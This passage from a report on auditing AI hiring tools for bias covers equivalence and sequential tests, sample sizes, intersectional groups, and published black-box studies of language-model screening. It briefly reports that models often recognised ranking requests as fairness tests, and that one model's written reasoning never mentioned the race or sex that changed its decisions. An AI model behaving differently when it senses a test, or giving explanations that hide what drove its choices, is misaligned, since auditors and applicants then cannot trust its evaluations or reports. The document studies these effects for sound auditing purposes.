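Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the provider has to produce enough evidence to reject it. According to *Replication of null results*, researchers developed the method for clinical trials to assess whether a new treatment that is cheaper or has fewer side effects is practically equivalent to the established one.

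*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a common version made up of two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of five points, one checks that the tool doesn't favour men by five points or more, and the other checks the same for women. The tool must pass both. A tester can run the two together by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the gap. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains that the result shows equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at its own end.

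The two kinds of test can give any combination of answers:

| CVs per group | Selection rates | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Gap shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% and 35% | −1.3 to 21.3 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 40.5% and 39.5% | −2.6 to 4.6 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 44% and 36% | 4.4 to 11.6 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 41% and 39% | 0.9 to 3.1 | Yes | Yes |

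The tool with rates of 41% and 39% almost certainly treats the groups differently, but the provider has kept a promise to keep the gap within five points. The tool with rates of 44% and 36% hasn't passed, but the employer can't quite prove that the provider broke its promise, because a true gap of 4.5 points is still plausible. To prove that, the employer would need the whole interval to lie above five points.

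A provider that advertises its tool as free of unwanted bias within a stated tolerance should bear the burden of proof when a test result is inconclusive, because it made the claim and can pay for a larger test. An employer that wants to publicly accuse the provider of selling a biased tool should likewise need evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

In an equivalence test, the tester has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. *Replication of null results* calls this decision the main challenge, and Lakens recommends basing it on the smallest difference that matters.

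### How many CVs a test needs

If two groups each have n CVs and selection rates near p, the 95% interval for the gap extends about

h = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

on either side of the observed figure. Rearranging gives the number of CVs needed per group:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96/h)².

With selection rates near 40%, the results are as follows.

| Width of the interval | CVs needed per group |
|---|---|
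| ± 10 points | 184 |
| ± 5 points | 738 |
| ± 2 points | 4,610 |
| ± 1 point | 18,440 |

Halving the width takes four times as many CVs, because n is inversely proportional to the square of h. A provider that promises a one-point tolerance therefore needs a far larger test than one that promises a five-point tolerance.

Passing an equivalence test takes more CVs than the table suggests, because the observed gap varies by chance even if the true gap is zero. With 1,000 CVs per group and a tolerance of five points, a tool with no true gap would pass slightly less than half the time. It would need about 1,650 per group for an 80% chance of passing. A tool with a true gap of two points would need about 3,300 per group for the same chance, so a provider can reduce the number of CVs it needs by making its tool fairer.

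Comparing true positive rates takes more applicants, because only the qualified ones count. When the rates are near 80%, an interval of plus or minus two points requires about 3,070 qualified people per group. If 30% of the applicants in group B are qualified, the test needs about 10,200 applicants from that group alone.

The improved version of the shortlisting tool found 80% of the 500 qualified people in group A and 80% of the 300 in group B. The rates are equal for these applicants, but the employer wants to know about future ones. If these applicants are treated as a sample, the 90% interval for the difference between the two rates is plus or minus 4.8 points, just inside a five-point tolerance. If the tool had rejected one more qualified person from group B, the interval would have reached beyond five points and the tool would have failed.

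Paired tests need far fewer CVs. As before, u and v are the shares of CVs that the tool shortlists only under the man's name and only under the woman's. The uncertainty about the gap u − v comes almost entirely from the CVs whose result changes. If 2% change, about equally in each direction, an interval of plus or minus one percentage point takes about 770 pairs, compared with 18,440 CVs per group in a group comparison. But the paired test shows only whether the name matters, which is a narrower question.

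These calculations assume that the test CVs are a random sample of the kind of CVs the employer will receive. If they aren't, submitting more of them narrows the interval but doesn't correct the estimate.

### When a test finds no failures

If a tester swaps the names on 300 CVs and no decision changes, the tester can be 95% confident only that the name changes fewer than 1% of decisions. This follows from the rule of three. If the name changed the decision for a share p of all CVs, the chance of seeing no change in n CVs would be (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. For an employer with 10,000 applicants, the name could still change the decision for nearly 100 people.

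The provider needs about 600 pairs without a failure to support a promise that the name changes the shortlist in fewer than one pair in 200. If one pair fails, it needs about 950. The pairs must also be independent. Six hundred pairs that a language model made by lightly rewording ten CVs contain much less information than pairs based on 600 different applicants, because a tool that handles one of the ten correctly will probably handle its variants correctly too.

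### Many groups and combinations of groups

A tool can treat men and women equally, and also treat ethnic groups equally, while treating some combinations very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a system that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the acceptance rates are:

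| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tester who looked only at the totals would see no difference. The example is extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar but less severe violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up study, common methods for making models fair often equalised results for single characteristics but left substantial gaps for combinations of them.

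Testing every combination of characteristics can leave too few people in each group for a precise estimate. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 combinations. If 2,000 applicants were spread evenly over them, each group would contain 25 people, and the 95% interval for a selection rate near 40% would be plus or minus 19 percentage points.

A tester can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect system is unfair to the group consisting of everyone it misjudged. The tester therefore has to define groups by characteristics that can be described without looking at the results, such as sex, age and ethnic origin.

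Even with that restriction, finding the worst-treated combination can be hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory, roughly that of finding which rule of a given type best fits noisy data. No fast method is expected to solve every case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. An employer could train a simple model to predict the tool's decisions from protected characteristics alone. If the model predicts that the tool will rarely shortlist women over 50 with a disability, the employer can investigate that group.

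Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that the amount of data needed grows with the number of characteristics and not with the much larger number of combinations. This weighting gives small groups weaker protection. Suppose a tool shortlists 38% of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 2% of them. The weighted gap is 0.02 × 38, or 0.76 points, which is within a one-point limit. An employer that cares about such a group has to test it separately, with extra CVs.

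Comparing many groups also creates false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each gap needs a p-value below 0.0025. Keeping the confidence intervals as narrow as before then takes about 2.4 times as many CVs. Another remedy is to use half the data to find groups that seem badly treated, then test only those groups on the other half.

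The correction protects a provider from false accusations. It isn't needed when the provider wants to prove that the gap is within tolerance for all 20 groups, because the tool must pass all 20 equivalence tests. If one group's true gap is too large, the tool has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all 20. But a good tool may fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. The provider therefore needs a much larger sample to prove a claim about 20 groups than about one. It must also report every group it tested, since leaving out the failures would make the claim worthless.

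### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of CVs in advance can be wasteful. If the tool rejects the first 50 women and accepts the first 50 men, the tester doesn't need to run the other 4,500 pairs. But a tester who checks an ordinary p-value after every CV and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will wrongly flag far more than 5% of fair tools as biased. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who never stops checking is certain to find a "significant" result eventually, even if the tool is fair.

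Their alternative treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose the provider promises that the tool judges at least 90% of people correctly in every sizeable group, but the tester suspects that the figure for people with foreign qualifications is nearer 60%. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each wrong decision multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each correct one by 0.6/0.9, or ⅔. If the tool is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1, so the tester gains nothing on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every CV, stop at any time, and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

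The uneven tool is right for only half the applicants with foreign qualifications. If it makes three mistakes on the first five of their CVs, the stake reaches 4³ × (⅔)², or about 28, and the test ends. But the tool is right for 94.1% of applicants overall, so if the tester draws CVs from all of them, the stake tends to shrink and the tester will probably never find the problem, however many CVs they check.

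Zhou and colleagues let the tester switch groups during testing, based on earlier results. In simulations, a tester who already knew which group the model served badly needed only about 15 to 25 cases to prove it. They also tried the method on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the kind of fact. The adaptive method came to concentrate on the kinds of fact the model handled poorly, although these were not specified in advance.

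A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second hypothesis, that the tester's strategy will eventually find a group that falls below the standard. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that a pass shows the system is sound for every sizeable group only if the strategy would find any failing group given enough time, and even then only in the limit of a very large testing budget. In their simulations, less adaptive audits often passed models that had a failing group. Their experiments also ignored groups smaller than 5% of cases, a cutoff that would exclude the 40 applicants with foreign qualifications, who are only 2%.

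*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) uses the same betting approach to monitor many groups at once. The tester keeps a separate stake for each group and has to combine them. With ten groups and a 5% risk of error, the Bonferroni method raises the alarm when the largest stake reaches 200, rather than the 20 needed for a single group. The other methods in the table raise it when the combined figure reaches 20.

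| | Ten stakes of 2 | One stake of 1,000 and nine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stake | 2, no alarm | 1,000, alarm |
| Average of the stakes | 2, no alarm | 100, alarm |
| Product of the stakes | 1,024, alarm | 2, no alarm |
| Halfway between average and product | 513, alarm | 51, alarm |

The product works well when a tool treats many groups slightly wrongly, and the largest stake or the average works well when it treats one group very wrongly. The tester doesn't know in advance which applies, so Bharti and colleagues recommend the halfway figure. In simulations with 250 streams of data, it was nearly as fast as the best method in both situations. Used alone, the product raised no alarm within 1,000 steps when only a few streams had a problem. An alarm shows that at least one group has a gap, but the tester still has to find out which.

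### How much a sequential test saves

The savings depend mainly on how far the true gap is from the tolerance. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) used two sets of American census data to test models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They set a tolerance of five points for the gap between men and women and a limit of 4,000 queries. After each query, their test could accept the model, reject it or continue, and it was inconclusive if it reached the limit or ran out of available cases. They ran it 20 times for each model. The table below shows three cases in which a model's gap exceeded the tolerance and the tester saw only decisions. The first and last rows are for the same model.

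| Measure | True gap | Average queries | Correctly rejected | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rates | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The sequential test needed less than a twentieth of its budget to prove a large violation, but a modest one used up most of the budget and often remained unproved. A fixed-size test was right every time in all three cases. For the true positive rates, the comparison is unfair because the fixed-size test used all 3,362 people in the data who actually earned more than $50,000. Pitsiorlas and colleagues calculated the true gap from those same people, so the fixed-size test could hardly have been wrong.

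Testers sometimes needed fewer queries when they could see more than the model's decisions. For the model with a 9.2-point gap, the average fell from 2,349 queries to 708 when the tester could see the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. But the tester was then comparing average raw numbers instead of selection rates, and the two can differ. For the model with a 7.5-point gap in true positive rates, the extra information made little difference. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also don't guarantee their test's error rates. In two of 20 runs, it wrongly rejected a model whose true positive rates actually differed by only 0.9 points.

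### Choosing which CVs to submit

A tester can also use fewer queries by choosing the most informative cases. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, start with a large pool of texts whose correct answers and groups they know, and submit a few to the system. They then train two small language models to imitate the scores returned so far, one making the gap between groups as large as those scores allow and the other making it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two estimates. They next submit the texts on which the two models' scores differ most, and repeat the process until the range is narrow enough.

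They measured the gap between groups in ranking quality, meaning how reliably the system scores a correct case above an incorrect one within each group. On a hate speech detector that they had deliberately made biased, the method brought the average error down to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 144 queries, while sampling evenly from each group took 5,956. They also asked GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, to infer people's occupations from short biographies, and compared men with women. On this task, the method needed 340 queries and even sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the difference on the biographies was much smaller, with 148 queries instead of 212, and the method did worse than simple sampling during the first hundred or so queries.

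The true gap fell within the calculated range more than 95% of the time for the hate speech detector, but less often for the biographies, where the small imitations were less like the commercial model. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. They add that even a narrow range applies only to one measure, one set of texts and one moment in time.

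An employer would also have trouble knowing when to stop testing. The researchers could tell that 340 queries were enough because they had the model's scores for the whole pool of about 50,000 biographies and could compare each estimate with the true gap. An employer testing a hiring tool has only the calculated range to judge by. It also needs a pool of CVs with reliable labels before it can start.

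## What black-box tests of hiring models have found

Economists' paired tests of human employers show how large a gap recruiters produce, and researchers have copied their design to test language models.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented CVs. They randomly gave half the CVs distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name therefore increased callbacks by 50%, about as much as eight extra years of experience would.

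Stronger CVs raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names. The gap was therefore 2.3 percentage points among weaker CVs and 4.1 among stronger ones, so a test that uses CVs of only one quality level may misjudge the gap at other levels.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The companies contacted men and women equally often on average, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women. An average over many employers, or over many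 AI models, is therefore not a reliable measure of bias in any one of them.

Both experiments measured only an employer's first response, not job offers or pay. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers were responding to the social class a name suggests. They compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship.

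### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

Gao and colleagues adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to language models. They built four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Another 48,048 pairs compared men with women.

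The table gives race and sex gaps in percentage points. A positive race gap favours white names, and a positive sex gap favours men. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. The first three columns of figures come from the race test.

| Model | Share approved | Pairs with only the white name approved | Pairs with only the Black name approved | Race gap | Sex gap |
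|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40* | Not reported |
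| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

The race gap depends only on pairs in which the two profiles received different answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points. If neither group had an advantage, each of these 1,396 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, and about 698 would favour the white name. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b and c for the two counts, it calculates

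χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The four pairs for each posting are not independent, but the result held when Gao and colleagues allowed for this.

Gao and colleagues describe the GPT-3.5-turbo gap as larger than the human gap, which they cite as 1.6 percentage points. But it is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result. The relative gaps differ because the model approved nearly everyone. The model was about 2% less likely to approve applicants with Black names than those with white names, while the companies were about 8% less likely to contact them. The model's gap looks larger when measured in rejections, because it rejected Black names roughly a quarter more often than white ones.

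GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model with a significant gap in favour of white names or men. All 13 later models leaned towards Black names, and in seven of them the gap was significant after correction. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models with human values first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but they did not test how training affected the results, and they included only one model from the earlier generation. All the models also judged the same profiles, so a peculiarity of the names or postings could have pushed several of them in the same direction.

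A model's bias in favour of Black applicants does not make up for human bias against them. If a model favours Black names at one employer and recruiters favour white names at another, each bias harms different people. Gao and colleagues conclude that a screening tool should favour neither group.

The gap can also be close to zero even when names strongly affect the answers. GPT-oss-120b had a race gap of only 0.16 points, but its answers differed in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as for GPT-3.5-turbo. Since it approved only 13% of profiles, it must have approved just one of the two candidates in about 60% of the pairs in which it approved anyone. These differences may come from individual names or from random variation in the answers, since Gao and colleagues did not compare two names from the same group or repeat identical requests. The model's results need particular caution because it approved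 45% of profiles in the sex test, which used the same postings and instructions.

### Salaries, job lists and recommendations

A model may treat men and women alike when shortlisting but not when suggesting a salary. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous CVs into twelve versions, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models read each version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with training in fairness. The models estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

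The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The role described as fairness-trained did not reliably reduce the gap.

Besides changing the name, Keita and colleagues gave these versions different pronouns and stereotyped descriptions. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the equivalent man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effects, they took 300 of the CVs and combined each sex's name line (name, title and pronouns) with each kind of description. The table shows how much the male name line and the male description each raised the salary when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter. The asterisk again marks an effect that is not significant.

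| Model | Male name line | Male description | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The description explains the whole gap for GPT-4o-mini. In the senior expert role, the description had a significant effect for all four models, but the name line did only for Llama.

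It is debatable whether the effect of the description counts as unwanted bias, because experience as a technical lead could be relevant to pay. But if men and women with the same experience describe it in these different ways, the wording is a stand-in for sex, and the employer should worry. Keita and colleagues took most of the phrases from lists written by a language model and did not check them with people, so their experiment cannot show how often this happens.

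A tester can easily mistake random variation in the job lists for bias. GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs for the male and female versions of a CV had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. This is not by itself strong evidence of different treatment, because the lists also vary when the request stays the same. In a smaller test with eight CVs, two answers to the same request overlapped by 0.52 and the lists for men and women by 0.53, so changing the sex made no detectable difference beyond the model's usual inconsistency.

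In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) report work from 2024 on older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical CVs. Nearly all the models rated women as better qualified, but most recommended lower pay for them. An employer that uses one tool both to shortlist applicants and to propose salaries should therefore test each use separately.

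In one example from Roy and colleagues, a model gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. This difference would change a typical applicant's result at a threshold of 80 but not at 60. The researchers compared 45 pairs of name groups for each version of a CV, so a few large differences could arise by chance.

### Adding a real company to the instructions

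Many tests give a model only a short instruction and a CV, while an employer would probably tell it more about the company and the job. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of adding such details. With simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, they found almost no gap between Black and white candidates or between men and women. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

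Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model from the French company Mistral, the race gap rose from 2 to 11 points. These figures are averages over four warnings against discrimination, and the gap reached 15 points with some combinations of model, warning and context.

The effects of changing the prompt were hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks used Meta's description of itself and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited them to the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's references to diversity, which the researchers suspected were causing the gaps, made little difference.

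Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed this bias. In one setting, changing the candidate's race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer should therefore compare decisions on CVs that differ only in race or sex, and not treat a neutral-sounding explanation as evidence of fairness.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by altering each model's internal activity while it processed a CV. A provider with access to the model could try this, but an employer limited to black-box testing could only measure the result. The tests also did not closely match real hiring, since they used information technology CVs and usually left out a detailed job description. They are therefore better evidence that context can matter than of how large the gap would be at a particular company.

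### Signs other than a name

Karvonen and Marks also tested a stand-in for race by adding membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous CVs. Some models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Universities also differ in prestige and region, so this comparison isolates race less well than swapping names does. But the internal change the researchers made to the models to remove the effect of race reduced this gap too, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

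Dialect can also signal race, and older models responded to it very differently from an explicit mention of race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts in African American English or standard American English. One text contained "they be feelin too real" and its counterpart "they feel too real". The researchers then asked the models what the writer was like and which jobs would suit them.

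The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and associated them with negative words such as "lazy". But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes, so a test that mentioned race openly would have missed the problem. The newest model tested was GPT-4, and the texts were things like social media posts, so the findings don't show how a current tool would score CVs. They are a reason to test dialect separately if a tool reads cover letters or interview transcripts, where an applicant's dialect is easier to notice.

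In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues looked for associations that models do not state openly. They gave a model a list of career and family words and asked it to pair each with a man's or a woman's name. The score, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is the share of career words paired with the man's name plus the share of family words paired with the woman's name, minus 1. If a model pairs seven of eight career words with Ben and six of eight family words with Julia, it scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.625. A model with no such association would score about zero.

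Bai and colleagues found that models that passed tests of explicit bias still made stereotyped associations, such as pairing the male name Ben with "career", and that these associations were related to the models' choices in simulated decisions. A word-association test doesn't measure hiring decisions, so it can only suggest where to look for bias in a hiring tool. They also found that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it judged people separately than when it compared them, so a tool that scores one CV at a time could behave differently from one that ranks several together.

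Different signs that a person belongs to the same group can produce different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the sign used. A tester who finds that Black names have no effect cannot assume the same of universities, club memberships or dialect.

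### Why the results differ

These studies differed in their models, signs of group membership, outputs, instructions and contexts, usually in several at once, so comparing results for the same model helps narrow down why the results differ. In two of the studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave yes-or-no answers about people with different names. Its race gap was 0.37 points for Gao and colleagues and at least 6 points for Karvonen and Marks when they used Meta's description. Gao and colleagues also named the company and its location, so those details alone probably don't explain the difference. The description of the company's culture, the warnings against discrimination and the choice of CVs remain possible causes.

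Two studies of GPT-4o-mini appear to disagree about gender, but their findings on the effect of a name do not contradict each other. Gao and colleagues found that the model approved women 1.85 points more often than men. Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for men, but it showed no significant preference for the man's name when both versions had the same description.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to isolate the effect of how models are asked to judge applicants. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked five newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.6 Terra) to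 rate applicants, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four.

They did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the race gap in yes-or-no decisions was only 0.2 points, and its interval stayed within half a point of zero. This figure pools five models, so a gap in one of them might not show. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, favoured Black names by about one point in the test by Gao and colleagues. The hiring results also rest on only 12 basic CVs.

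Being listed first raised a CV by an average of 0.11 places in the ranking. This was about twice the largest effect of group membership, though the difference could be due to chance. If a tester always put the man's CV first, this advantage would look like sex bias, so testers should randomize or balance the order.

Ranking otherwise identical CVs was uninformative because the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time, whether the CVs differed in the applicant's race or only in a hobby. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models also nearly always identified it as a test of fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by mixing CVs of different quality and giving each group strong and weak ones equally often.

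Tests can easily fail to balance the CVs across the groups of names they compare. In one part of one study, a difference of 0.32 between Black and white names shrank to 0.01 after accounting for the two groups' names having appeared on different CVs.

To check whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran also planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a difference of 0.10 from zero. An employer can run a similar check on a paired test by subtracting three points from every woman's score in a copy of the results. If the analysis then shows no significant gap, its earlier finding of no bias is weak evidence.

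### How far a passed test reaches

If the shortlisting tool were built on GPT-5.4-mini, its provider could truthfully cite Gao and colleagues' finding that swapping white and Black names changes this model's approval rate by less than half a percentage point on average. That finding holds for yes-or-no answers about entry-level American jobs, with one short instruction and the model's reasoning switched off. The provider's tool gives scores from 0 to 100, uses its own instructions and may read warehouse CVs for a European employer, so the finding cannot show that the tool is unbiased.

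The employer should test the tool with its own job descriptions, company information and threshold. It should use several signs of group membership and examine every output it plans to use. If the employer later adds a description of its culture or asks for only the top 10% of applicants, it should repeat the test, because Karvonen and Marks found large gaps after such changes.

Published tests also cover only some of the models that providers might use. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that Gao and colleagues tested were mainly small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and included none of those companies' largest current models. Their study included no Mistral or Kimi models. Vohra and Ravikiran tested more capable models, but neither study covered the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

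None of these experiments on language models tested a finished commercial hiring product such as Workday's, with its own instructions, filters and thresholds. Most focused on race and sex, and none measured how the models treat older applicants or people with disabilities.

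## What a test before deployment leaves open

Suppose the shortlisting tool passes every test that the employer sets. It finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups, the sample is large enough to show that the difference is under five percentage points, and swapping names almost never changes a decision. The employer would like to conclude that the tool will not be biased when it handles real applicants. That conclusion follows only if four other things are true:

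1. The system in use is the one the employer tested.
2. The people it judges resemble the test cases.
3. The employer sets up the tool and acts on its output as it did in the test.
4. No bias arises that only use can produce.

Each of these assumptions can turn out to be false even if everyone acts in good faith. Anyone who relies on a test also assumes that the provider submitted for testing the same system it sells.

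### When the provider updates the system

Providers fix faults, retrain models and switch to newer language models. Some systems also change between releases because, as Adel and colleagues point out, a machine learning model can adapt to new data and later respond differently to the same input.

The cautious rule is to test every new version. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, investigate whether an auditor can instead work out in advance which updates would preserve a property of the old version. The property they mainly study is the size of the gap between two groups' selection rates.

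In Ajarra and Basu's set-up, the owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the old model's decisions. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model made those decisions, but the owner must say what kind it may switch to, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The auditor then looks for models of the new kind whose gap is within a margin ε of the old model's. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class. In a "weak" audit, the auditor finds one of them and estimates its gap. A "strong" audit requires finding them all.

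An earlier method, by Yan and Zhang, accepted an update only if the new model gave the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of cases. Those cases determined the old model's behavior so closely that the owner could hardly change anything. Ajarra and Basu's definition allows an update to change many individual decisions, as long as the gap stays the same.

That freedom also allows changes an employer may not want. The tool that shortlists 45% of group A and 31% of group B has a gap of 14 points. An update that shortlists 60% and 46% preserves the gap, but so does one that shortlists 31% of group A and 45% of group B, because the definition ignores which group is ahead. An update could also keep both rates but shortlist less qualified people from one group. An employer that cares about true positive rates would have to audit those as well.

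Ajarra and Basu also calculate how much data an auditor needs. If the owner will choose from a finite number of models, |F|, and the auditor accepts a risk δ of getting the wrong answer, a weak audit needs a sample of the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8|F|/δ).

The formula gives about 86,000 cases for 1,000 candidate models, with a margin of five percentage points and a 5% risk. For a million candidates, it gives about 136,000 cases, only 58% more. These are worst-case figures, and an auditor may need far fewer cases.

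Most model classes contain infinitely many models, so an auditor can't count them. Ajarra and Basu instead count the gaps in selection rate that the models can produce between groups. With three applicants, two from group A and one from group B, a model can accept or reject them in eight ways, but the gap has only five possible values: zero, or 50 or 100 percentage points in either direction. The auditor has to distinguish only those five values, while learning the model itself would require distinguishing all eight sets of decisions.

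They use this count to define a measure of complexity called the statistical parity (SP) dimension. They prove that a weak audit is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite, and that the data needed grows at least in proportion to the dimension divided by ε². Neither kind of audit is possible if the new models can be unlimitedly complex, meaning that for any number of cases, however large, there is some set of that size that they could sort in every possible way. This result doesn't apply to real models, which have a limited number of parameters. But if a provider reserves the right to switch to any model at all, an auditor can't do either kind of audit.

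In experiments on the COMPAS data and on student performance records, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 on the student data. Both errors exceed the half-point margin the researchers had set, and 2.3 points is nearly half of a five-point tolerance.

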